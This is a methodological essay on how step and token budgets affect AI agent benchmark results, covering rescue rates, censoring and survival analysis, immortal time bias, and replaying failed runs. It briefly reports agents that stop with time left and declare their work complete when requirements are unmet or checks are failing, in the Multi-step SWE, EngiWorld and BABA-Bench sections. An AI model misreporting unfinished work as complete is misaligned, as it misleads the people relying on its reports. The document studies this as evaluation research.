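*Bellman Language Models* includes a baseline of this kind for customer support with faulty phones. A program that used no language model chose its actions from the customer's replies and the account data, and solved 90 of 114 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, working alone, solved 31. In 76 of its 83 failures, it handed the customer to a human while the program's computed policy still had actions to try. These failures seem to come from the agent rather than the task.

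The program's one advantage, having learned from other tasks how often each fault occurs, seems to have mattered little. When Qwen handled the situations the program didn't cover, the combination solved 102 tasks with the computed order of checks and 97 with a random order.

Designers can also use such a solver to set the budget directly, by choosing the success rate they want to be achievable. In the invoice task with ten plausible suppliers, an agent needs 11 accesses for a 90% chance of success and 12 for certainty. Twelve is four times the full-information minimum, but with only three suppliers, five accesses would guarantee success.

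## Do failed agents succeed when given more steps?

A reference solution can show that a task fits its budget, but it can't show whether the budget made a particular agent fail. The most direct test is to raise the cap, hold everything else fixed, and count the failures that turn into successes. *Reveree* calls their share the rescue rate:

```
rescue rate = failures that succeed under the higher cap / failures retested
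```

"Everything else" includes the model, the prompt, the tools, the scorer and every other limit on the run.

### Resuming a run or starting again

An evaluator can resume a stopped run by restoring the environment and conversation as they were at the cutoff. Everything before the cutoff stays the same, so if the resumed run succeeds, the extra steps caused the success.

The alternative is to restart the failed tasks from the beginning under the higher cap. This is easier because it needs no saved state, but a second attempt may succeed for reasons unrelated to the cap. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, whatever the cap. It fails about 70 of them. If it retries those 70 under a higher cap, it passes about 21, so the rescue rate is 30% even though the extra steps did nothing. Rerunning the same failures under the old cap would reveal this, because about 30%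 would pass there too. So would rerunning all 100 tasks under the new cap, because the agent would again pass about 30.

Another method is to do one long run and record the step at which it first succeeds. A run that first succeeds at step 130 counts as a failure under a cap of 100 and a success under a cap of 150. This gives the same answer as resuming, and one set of runs covers every cap up to the highest.

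Resuming a stopped run and reading scores off a long run both assume that the agent would have acted the same way under either cap, which is doubtful if it knows its budget. An agent with 100 steps may start writing its report at step 80, while one with 200 may still be gathering material at step 100. Reading a 100-step score off the second agent's run would make the lower cap look more harmful than it is. The first agent may already have rushed or committed to a poor answer by the time its run is resumed. When agents know their budget, the fairest comparison uses fresh runs at each cap, with enough repeats to average out chance.

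### A cap that mattered: Odysseys

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 long tasks on the live web, such as finding ten knee surgeons in New York and listing them in a spreadsheet. Tasks have about six requirements on average. A language model judges each requirement separately, and a run succeeds only if it meets them all. The main test allowed 100 steps, where a step is one call to the agent's model.

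Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeded on 44.5% of tasks at 100 steps and 76.5% at 200. That is a rise from 89 tasks to 153, a net gain equal to 58% of the original failures. (The paper gives the first count as 86 in one place, but its breakdown by difficulty adds up to 89.)

The paper doesn't report whether the longer runs continued the earlier ones or started afresh. This matters less than it would for a rescue rate, because the comparison covers all 200 tasks, not only the ones that failed. In fresh runs, chance should turn some successes into failures as well as some failures into successes, so it would be very unlikely to raise the overall score by 32 points.

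Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of Opus's runs reached the cap. Jang and colleagues calculate that if all of them had eventually succeeded, the score would have been 86%. Adding 14.5 points to the actual score of 76.5% would give 91%, so about ten of the capped runs must already have met every requirement. The remaining 14% of tasks failed for reasons other than the cap.

Some runs that hit the cap also look unlikely to benefit from a moderately higher limit. In one, Opus spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel rates for a birthday weekend in New York and never wrote the trip summary the user had asked for.

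The same increase did not help Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. On 76 of the hard tasks, Qwen solved one within 100 steps and no others by step 200, while Opus's success rate rose from about 10% to 64.5%. Only 10.5% of Qwen's runs reached the higher cap, and in many of its failures it switched between browser tabs without making progress.

### From two hours to fourteen

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much larger increases. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how models perform over a wide range of token budgets. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has an 80% chance of completing.

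On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon at the current frontier rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looked faster at the higher budget, where the fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If that steepness is the rate at which horizons double, the doubling time is about 38% shorter.

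AISI attributes both effects to the number of tokens that long tasks need. That number grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, even when counting only the successful run of each task that used the fewest tokens. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so a cap of 2.5 million cuts off long tasks first. Newer models can solve more of those long tasks, so the cap lowers their scores the most. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

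*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the sweeps, covers 71 cybersecurity tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens. The researchers took the results for lower budgets from these same long runs instead of running the agents separately with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The 2-hour figure therefore shows how far agents had got after 2.5 million tokens of a long run. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more sparingly and done better.

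The horizons are also estimates from a curve fitted to results on one kind of task. AISI cautions that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and it has tested the link between human time and tokens only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

Other subjects gave mixed results. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five further benchmarks and compared their scores at a typical published budget with those at a much higher one:

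| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Higher budget | Increase | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 points |
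| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two programming benchmarks partly reflect small increases in budget. AISI found that performance on them improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a 625-fold increase barely changed the score. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

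More tokens also meant more chances to answer. Agents could submit up to 999 times, and a run counted as a success if any submission was right. In half of the runs, agents got feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it, so part of the improvement came from retrying until an answer was marked correct.

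The scoring also hides any harm from continuing too long, because a right answer still counts if the model later submits a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### How large a budget is informative?

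A low score at a small budget may only show that the budget was too small. AISI is therefore working to define *minimum informative budgets* by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues use a related check on the overall score. They compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and convert the difference into a rate of growth:

```
growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2
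```

They treat growth below one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a plateau means the last doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points.

This standard is strict because two late successes are enough to count as continued growth. A model's Terminal-Bench curve covers 430 runs, five on each of 86 tasks, so two successes add only 0.47 points. By this rule, all six models' scores were still growing at 10 million tokens, although going beyond the typical budget had raised them by only 1.3 points on average. A budget can therefore fail this check even when a larger one would give nearly the same score.

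A success rate that seems to level off can also start rising again with more steps. Under the 100-step cap in *Odysseys*, improvement slowed after about 80 steps. With 200 steps, Opus's success rate kept rising, including a gain of 9.5 points in the last 20 steps.

The right budget also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On the 20-hour network attack, the oldest and newest models both reached a plateau, probably because the oldest had stopped making progress and the newest had already completed most of the attack. A budget that was informative for earlier models therefore needs to be checked again for a stronger one.

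### Agents that stop with time left

Other benchmarks contain many failures in which the agent never reached the limit. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 engineering requests, such as upgrading an interpreter to the next version of its language. Each request had its own budget of two to four hours and started from the code the agent had left after the previous one.

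Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed request used between 24% and 37% of its budget, with more than an hour left. Qwen 3.8 Max was an exception and ran out of time in 39% of its failures.

In a sample of 2,157 final reports and endings from failed requests, agents gave the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3%. In 52%, they described the work as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, they named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

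The time limits seem reasonable. Every request has a reference solution, and expert reviewers checked whether the work fitted its time limit. A model's successful and failed attempts at the same request also took about equally long.

A longer limit would probably not help an agent that considers its work finished after 40 minutes, but nobody raised the limit to check. Zeng and colleagues say their runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom used up the one they had. More time on a later request might also do little if the agent inherits faulty code from an earlier one. Agents passed 70% of requests that followed a success and only 14% of those that followed a failure, though this may be partly because some projects are harder throughout.

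Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) found a similar pattern in *BABA-Bench*, where agents help simulated patients obtain care, which involves contacting insurers, clinics and suppliers. Each run allows 150 actions, and the prompt shows how many remain. Of 1,053 runs that didn't reach all the required outcomes, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared the case finished with work still to do. Another 219 (21%) reached the action limit.

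These agents could see the limit, so some of the 744 may have stopped early because they had too few actions left to finish. That can't be the usual explanation for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which averaged only 46 steps per case and never reached the limit in its 87 incomplete runs. Other models used all 150 actions much more often. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, did so in 54% of its runs. Vasudevan and colleagues think a larger budget might help models like Inkling but is unlikely to help those that stop early.

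They also gave two models a verified route through each case, without changing the action limit. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. So 150 actions were enough to carry out a known plan in nearly every run, though they may not be enough to find one.

### When one limit hides another

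Most failures in *Reveree* ended at a spending limit or a cap on planning rounds. The researchers raised each limit separately and retested failures of the matching kind. They also tried prompts that urged Codex, which usually gave up, to persist. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Agent | Change | Failures retested | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spending limit raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
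| GPT-5 | Spending limit raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| GPT-5 | Planning rounds raised from 30 to 50 | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| Codex | Prompt to persist | 47 | 7 (15%) |
| Codex | Prompt to persist and not give up | 41 | 4 (10%) |

Many of the runs that still failed used up the larger step limit too. Others reached a different limit. When Codex no longer gave up, it reached the cap on planning rounds, and when GPT-5 had more rounds, it reached its spending limit. A run with several limits ends at whichever it reaches first, so raising one may add only a few steps. Raising all the limits together would better measure their combined effect.

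*Reveree* interprets these results as a sign that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. The run times fit this view, since about 85% of successes came within five minutes and failures typically ran six to eight times as long as successes. But a cap also cuts off runs that would have succeeded later, which would make this pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

The rescue rates are uncertain. Each setting had one attempt per challenge, with no reported rerun under the old limits as a control, so some rescues may be due to luck. The samples are also small, and four rescues out of 28 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 31%.

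The increases were modest too. Five dollars is 1.7 times the original budget, whereas the AISI sweep covered a 20-fold range. AISI's cybersecurity tasks are of a related type, in which the agent must find a hidden string, and around 8% of them needed at least 10 million tokens. *Reveree* provides good reason to doubt that a slightly higher limit would have changed much, but little evidence about what a tenfold increase would do.

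### Reaching a limit doesn't prove a trap

A large share of runs ending at the cap may not mean that the cap is too low. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested seven models on professional engineering software, usually with a limit of 200 turns for mouse-and-keyboard tasks and 100 for typed-command tasks. The turn limit ended 55% of the failed mouse-and-keyboard runs and 36% of the failed typed-command runs.

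Agents using the mouse and keyboard need many turns for work that a short script could do at once, so the limit may be tight for them. Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 40.5 out of 100 on these tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 2.0 under the same limits. Many of the tasks therefore fit the limit, and the weaker model's failures on those can't be evidence that the limit made them impossible. The question remains open for the 129 of 306 tasks on which all seven models scored zero, counting both ways of operating the software.

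The strongest models instead mostly failed by declaring the work complete when their designs didn't meet the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 87% of its failures and Opus 5 in 74%. Extra turns might also have helped the other models less than expected, because each agent could see only its most recent 15 turns.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case, because they had verified that every task could be solved within the limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 still reached a limit in five of its 11 failures (45%) on customer service tasks for a simulated shop, and in five of six (83%) on tasks with customer-management software. Elsewhere, rates this high might lead a reader to suspect that the benchmark was impossible.

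Song and colleagues then tested the effect of the limits without raising them. They changed the tools so that one call also returned the result the agent was likely to need next. For example, an agent that looked up a customer's profile also received the customer's orders, which saved a turn. In the other set of tasks, a tool that listed support cases also returned their average handling time, so the agent no longer had to copy a long list of cases into a second request.

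Given more steps, GPT-4.1 solved three of the five capped tasks in each group. The original limits had probably kept it from solving those six tasks, even though each task had a solution within its limit. With so few tasks, chance could account for some of the difference.

Two of the tasks that still failed may not fit their budget, despite the verification. In both, the list of cases was so large that the run still exceeded the token limit. The tasks fit only if an agent can complete them without requesting the whole list.

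A limit can also start to matter when agents improve. On medical-record tasks, GPT-4.1 originally stopped before it had found all the relevant records, and none of its failed runs reached a limit. Better tools led it to retrieve more records, and four runs then ran out of tokens.

As in the *VeriWorld* mazes, the number of actions per step matters too. In *Odysseys*, GPT-5.4 averaged two and Opus 4.6 exactly one.

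### A decision table

You can narrow down why a run failed by checking whether it reached the step limit, whether the agent succeeded with a higher limit, and whether a known reference solution fits within the original limit. "No" in the third column means that all known solutions are too long.

| Reached the cap? | Rescued by a higher cap? | Reference solution fits? | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
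|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The budget was binding for this agent, but the task isn't a full trap | Whether an agent without the reference solution's knowledge could fit the budget |
| Yes | Yes | No | The budget was binding and may have made success impossible | Whether a shorter solution exists |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent was stuck, or the increase was too small | Whether the run met another limit, and whether it was still making progress |
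| Yes | No | No | The task, the budget or the agent could be at fault | Whether the task has any working solution, and how long it is |
| No | Yes | Yes | The second attempt was lucky, or knowing the new budget changed the agent's behaviour | How often the agent succeeds when rerun under the old cap |
| No | Yes | No | As above, but the original budget may also be too small | How many steps the successful run took |
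| No | No | Yes | The agent stopped early or made a fatal mistake | Where in the run its chance of success fell |
| No | No | No | The agent failed before the budget ran out, but might have been unable to succeed anyway | Whether the budget can be met at all, before blaming the agent |

If the harness resumed the original run, a success in the first two rows is direct evidence that the step limit caused the earlier failure. If the agent started over, the evaluator also needs to rerun those tasks under the old limit. The outcomes in the fifth and sixth rows can occur only if the agent makes a new attempt or the evaluator restarts it after it has chosen to stop.

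The first row does not rule out a budget that is too tight. In the ten-door task, a reference solution opens the right door at once, and an agent that misses twice succeeds when given eight more openings. The table then correctly shows a binding budget and no full trap, but V* was only 20% from the start.

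## What can be learned from runs that were cut off?

Rerunning every agent with a higher cap can cost too much, and an older model may no longer be available. Researchers can still answer some questions from the existing logs if the logs record how many steps each run took, how it ended, and whether it passed.

### Steps to success as a hidden time

Let T be the number of steps an agent needs to succeed at a task. If a run succeeds at step 31, T is 31, but if it is cut off at step 50, we know only that T is above 50, or infinite if the agent would never have succeeded. Statisticians call such a value *right-censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they usually use the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which dates from 1958.

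The estimate uses only the steps at which a run succeeded. For each one, it takes the share of the runs still going that did not succeed there, then multiplies these shares together:

```
estimated success by step t = 1 − Π (1 − d_s / n_s)     over all steps s ≤ t with a success

d_s = runs that succeed at step s
n_s = runs still going just before step s
```

Suppose ten runs have a cap of 50 steps. Four succeed, at steps 12, 20, 31 and 44. One quits at step 25, and five reach the cap:

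| Step | Runs still going | What happens | Estimated share without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | One succeeds | 9/10 = 90% |
| 20 | 9 | One succeeds | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 25 | 8 | One quits | 80% |
| 31 | 7 | One succeeds | 80% × 6/7 = 68.6% |
| 44 | 6 | One succeeds | 68.6% × 5/6 = 57.1% |
| 50 | 5 | Five reach the cap | 57.1% |

The estimated success rate by step 50 is 42.9%. Counting the quitter as a failure gives 4/10, or 40%. The estimate is higher because it assumes the quitter would have done as well as the seven other runs still going at step 25. Two of those seven succeeded, so the quitter counts as two sevenths of a success.

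Neither figure shows how many runs would have succeeded by step 100. The five capped runs might all have succeeded at step 51, or none might ever have succeeded, so if the run that quit counts as a failure, the success rate by step 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

*DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, treats every score of zero as a lower bound on what the agent could do with more time. It does so because 215 of its 450 pathfinding conversations reached the step cap, while only about a dozen ended at a wrong destination.

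Some runs can still be scored after they reach a limit. The scorer in *SWE-Serve* (2026), which covers software for running AI models, tests whatever code the agent has written when time or steps run out, and some of that code passes.

### Combining runs with different caps

If every run has the same cap and none quits, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share of runs that succeeded. It becomes more useful when caps differ. Suppose an evaluator has ten runs capped at 50 steps, of which four succeeded, and ten capped at 100, of which five succeeded by step 50 and two more by step 100.

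Nine of the 20 runs had succeeded by step 50, which leaves 55% without success. Only five of the unfinished runs continued past step 50, and three of those five still hadn't succeeded by step 100. The estimated success rate by step 100 is therefore 1 − 0.55 × 3/5, or 67%. Counting every capped run as a failure would give a success rate of 11/20, or 55%, because it assumes that none of the shorter runs would have succeeded after step 50.

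*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) pooled runs with caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and used them to calculate success rates at a range of simulated limits. This method works up to 2.5 million tokens. Beyond that, it would count runs stopped by the smaller cap as failures, whereas a Kaplan–Meier estimate would treat their outcomes as unknown.

The end of such a curve can depend on very few runs, as in the example, where only five runs determine everything after step 50. In *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*, Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026) recommend showing confidence intervals and the number of patients still under observation. An agent benchmark can likewise show confidence intervals and the number of runs still going.

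### Why quitting is different from reaching a cap

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is reliable only if censoring is *non-informative*. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical statistics tutorial, explains that this means people who drop out at a given time are as likely to have the event later as those who remain.

Raghu and colleagues require that, for a given task, the cap be independent of when the outcome would have become known. A cap fixed in advance usually meets this condition because it stops a run at, for example, step 50 whatever the agent is doing. The task matters because some benchmarks, such as *DetourBench*, give longer tasks larger budgets. An evaluator who pools tasks from such a benchmark would be using mostly long tasks to estimate what happens late in a run. Analysing each task separately avoids this.

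It also helps to measure T in the same units as the cap. A fixed token cap is neutral if T counts tokens, but it may not be if T counts steps, because an agent may write more when it is struggling and so reach the cap in fewer steps.

Whether an agent quits usually depends on how the run is going. An agent that gives up at step 25 has probably made less progress than one that continues, so the runs that continue are a poor guide to how it would have done. The same applies to runs stopped by a stall detector or by a monitor that ends runs likely to fail. Raghu and colleagues give such a monitor as an example that breaks their condition.

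An evaluator can test how much the assumption matters by analysing the data twice, once as if the runs that quit would have failed and once as if they would have succeeded. *Survival Analysis Part IV* suggests this for patients who leave a study in poor health. In the example, success by step 50 is 40% in the first analysis and 50% in the second. The difference is small because only one run in ten quit, but it could be very large for an agent such as Codex, which usually gave up when it failed in *Reveree*.

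Another partial remedy is to give extra weight to runs that continued but resembled those in which the agent quit. If the agent quit in half of the runs with repeated errors, each run with repeated errors that continued would count twice. Barenbrug and colleagues warn that this corrects only for characteristics that the researchers measured. For example, a log might show repeated errors but not that the agent had misunderstood the task.

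An ordinary benchmark score needs none of this, because a run that the agent decided to stop is a known failure within the budget. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* shows how wrong an estimate can be if researchers treat such an ending as censored. Of five patients with hip replacements, three need another operation and two die before they could need one. Only 60% have another operation, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100% because it assumes that the two who died would eventually have needed one too. Similarly, if an agent quits two of five runs early and the other three succeed at later steps, the estimated success rate is 100%, although the actual rate is 60%.

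*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) makes this distinction for robots that move objects between bins. If a robot loses an object outside its workspace, the time to success is counted as infinite. If time runs out while the robot is still working, the time is treated as censored. The resulting curves also show differences that a single score can hide. Of four robot control models, one ranked third by average time up to the cap but first by how often it would beat a human's time.

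### Scoring confidence when the outcome is unknown

Some agents state at each step how likely they are to succeed. Evaluators normally compare these estimates with the outcome, but a cut-off run has no outcome.

Raghu and colleagues solve this with *proper scoring rules*, under which an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. One such rule gives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence, F, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a cut-off run, they average the penalty over both possible outcomes:

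```
expected penalty = q · (1 − F)² + (1 − q) · F²
```

Here q is the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. If q is 70%, an agent that states 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while an agent that states 0% has an expected penalty of 0.70.

Evaluators usually don't know q, but they can estimate it by continuing the run many times from the cutoff. Raghu and colleagues also offer an approximation that avoids these extra runs by setting q to zero, which treats the run as a failure. The honest agent's penalty then rises to 0.49, while the agent that stated 0% has no penalty.

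This approximation rewards agents for predicting success before the cap rather than eventual success. This is appropriate when the cap is part of the task. If the cap exists only to save money, the approximation penalises an agent for correctly predicting that it would have succeeded with more steps. Leaving out cut-off runs is also risky, because Raghu and colleagues found that including them could change the verdict from completed runs alone.

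### Continuing a random sample

If an evaluator can continue some of the capped runs, choosing them at random lets the evaluator estimate what would have happened to the rest. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) use this idea in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* to predict how many steps a task will need.

Before each task, the method sets an upper bound on the number of steps needed to succeed. The bound is meant to be high enough for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%. The method raises later bounds when one proves too low (a miss) and lowers them when one proves high enough. But if the bound is 80 and the run is cut off at step 50 without success, nobody knows whether 80 steps would have been enough. Counting all such runs as misses makes later bounds too high, while ignoring them makes later bounds too low.

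Lotan and colleagues instead continue a random selection of runs up to the bound and give each observed miss extra weight. Suppose the bound would be too low for 20 of 100 runs, and the evaluator can continue one run in four. On average, 25 runs continue and five of them are misses. Each miss counts as four, which gives the correct estimate of 20.

With so few observed runs, the estimate can vary widely. To reduce this, the method also predicts the chance of a miss for every run, then corrects those predictions using the observed runs. The estimate is still right on average even if the predictions are poor. In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, the bounds were tighter and came closer to the target success rate than those of a simpler method with the same kind of weighting.

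If an evaluator continued only the most promising capped runs, the success rate of those runs would probably overstate how much a higher cap could help the others.

### What short runs can show

Another option is to assume that the number of steps or tokens needed to succeed follows a certain pattern, and fit that pattern to the short runs. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs on any one task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The agent's chance of success therefore stays low over a range of small budgets, then rises in an S-shaped curve.

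With this pattern, just 20 runs cut off at one million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. Using the shorter runs could save many tokens when the goal is to find out whether a new model is better.

Short runs are less useful for predicting a model's score at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve tasks earlier ones couldn't, and that it is hard to predict which tasks these will be. If a model never solves a task within one million tokens, it might need two million, or the task might be impossible for it, and the short runs alone may not show which.

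### Why the risk of failure seems to fall

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plots agents' success rates against the time people need for each task. Some researchers have used these curves to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a person would need for the task, but in 2026 he concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on.

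Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't show this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk never changes within any of them. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of work without failing 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of both at every length:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Fall from the row above |
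|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | – |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |

The overall success rate halves in the first hour, then falls by 18% and 11%. The risk of failure appears to decline only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by then. Zhao shows that the curves METR fits, however precisely researchers measure them, are also compatible with a risk that rises within every task.

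Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 81% for easy tasks and 1% for hard ones, which averages 41%. This equals the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, because two separate hours carry the same total risk as two consecutive hours if the risk is constant. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, and two one-hour runs are more likely to succeed than one two-hour run. More generally:

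```
P(two runs of length t both succeed) = P(one run of length 2^(1/k) · t succeeds)

k = 1: constant risk     k > 1: rising risk     k < 1: falling risk
```

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling risk. For the five most capable models in the first of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rising risk. Zhao got that result using pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might fail for a shared technical reason and so look more alike than they should.

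Results from the second release were less consistent. Three of the five leading models with enough runs in different batches showed a rising risk. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models clearly showed one.

These results assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. The data can't confirm either assumption. An apparent rise in risk could also mean that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

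The same mixing affects a Kaplan–Meier curve that covers many tasks. Agents finish the easy tasks early, so the later steps come mostly from hard ones. The curve can flatten even if the chance of success at each step stays constant within every task, so flattening doesn't prove that agents have become stuck.

### Runs that mention the deadline

Comparing runs by something that happens late in them can create a similar illusion. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model had 30 steps to solve hacking puzzles, and in some runs the prompt told it how many steps remained. In those runs, the model nearly always failed if it mentioned the limit in its reasoning.

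The median first mention of the limit came at step 28, when most of the runs that would succeed had already ended. Because quick successes ended before the model had a chance to mention the limit, the lower success rate among runs that mentioned it does not show that thinking about the deadline harmed the model.

Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed before step 28, and eight of the remaining 40 succeed afterwards. A random half of those 40 mention the limit, and this has no effect on them:

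| Group | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the limit | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Did not mention it, all runs | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Did not mention it, still going at step 28 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The 60-point difference between the first two groups comes entirely from how they were selected. Medical researchers call this *immortal time bias*. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a paper on a cancer drug, explains that patients whose tumours respond to treatment must have lived long enough to respond, while the other patients may have died sooner. It therefore compares only the patients still alive at each of a set of fixed dates. The last row of the table applies this method, called *landmark analysis*, to agents at step 28.

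The method removes the head start, but it discards everything that happened before the chosen step, and its result applies only to runs that reach that step. It also can't show that mentioning the limit caused a failure, since a struggling agent may be more likely to mention it.

The experiment's other comparison is better evidence about the effect of showing the limit. Gemma solved 65.5% of the puzzles when the number of remaining steps was shown and 67.6% when it wasn't, a difference small enough to be chance.

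### Replaying a failed run

A run may not stop at the step where it went wrong. In *RoboARC* (2026), on physical puzzles for robots, the step where a failed run stopped had typically taken about as long as the run's other steps. In 325 runs, the longest step was one that the agent got stuck on and never finished, but 104 of those runs stopped at a different step.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, looked for the turning point in an agent's failed runs by restarting the agent from successive points in them. For each point, they first repeated the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the system and checked that the outputs and files matched the original run's. They then gave the agent the conversation up to that point and let it continue with the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance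 of success from that point.

They ran Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 software repair tasks, with a budget of 100 steps, and took failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times. They dropped about a quarter of the runs they tried to replay because the outputs differed the second time. For each of the 47 remaining failed runs, they made eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they tested the steps in between. Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average, so the method is practical only for a small sample.

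In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success came in a single drop. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several steps. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first code change. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and successful continuations fell from nine in 32 to none in 32.

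These drops were hard to see in the logs. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and only seven of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Their own procedure for finding that step is too imprecise to give any one step much weight, since it found exactly the right step in only 28% of simulated repeats. They consider the *point of no return* more reliable. This is the earliest step after which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success stayed at or below 15%. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

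A drop can also come from the budget, because an agent that makes no progress for a while may not have enough steps left to finish. Shen and colleagues tested for this by replaying ten of the 47 runs with a full 100 steps from every restart point. In six of the ten, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position. Where the results differed, the drop moved later, so the shrinking budget had caused part of the late drop. In the main experiment, 31% of continuations ran out of steps. The share was 62% when the original run had reached the cap and 6% when the agent had submitted an answer.

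The budget mattered more for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. It ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, and the largest drop moved later in all ten runs that the researchers replayed with a full budget. For an agent like this, a replay that uses only the remaining steps can't show whether the agent had made a mistake or was too slow.

Replay can also help rule out a trap, because one agent's chance of success can't exceed V*. If eight of 32 continuations succeed, V* at that point is probably about 25% or more, so the point isn't a full trap. If none succeed, the agent is very unlikely to recover by itself, but a better policy might still succeed.

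## How can luck be separated from skill when agents are compared?

Traps and forced successes give every agent the same result, which pushes the agents' scores closer together. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 are impossible within the budget and 20 are forced successes. One agent scores 50% and another 40%. Both passed the 20 forced successes, so they passed 30 and 20 of the 50 tasks that an agent could either pass or fail. Their scores on those 50 tasks are 60% and 40%.

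The general formula is:

```
rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

The floor is the score an agent gets without the ability being tested, here 20%. The ceiling is the highest expected score any agent could reach, here 70%. If some tasks are partial traps, the ceiling is the average V* over all tasks. A lucky agent can then score above the ceiling, because V* is an expected score.

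When both agents face the same tasks, rescaling changes the size of the gap but never the order, because it subtracts the same floor from both scores and divides by the same number. It also doesn't make the gap more certain. Here it doubles both the gap, from 10 points to 20, and the margin of error.

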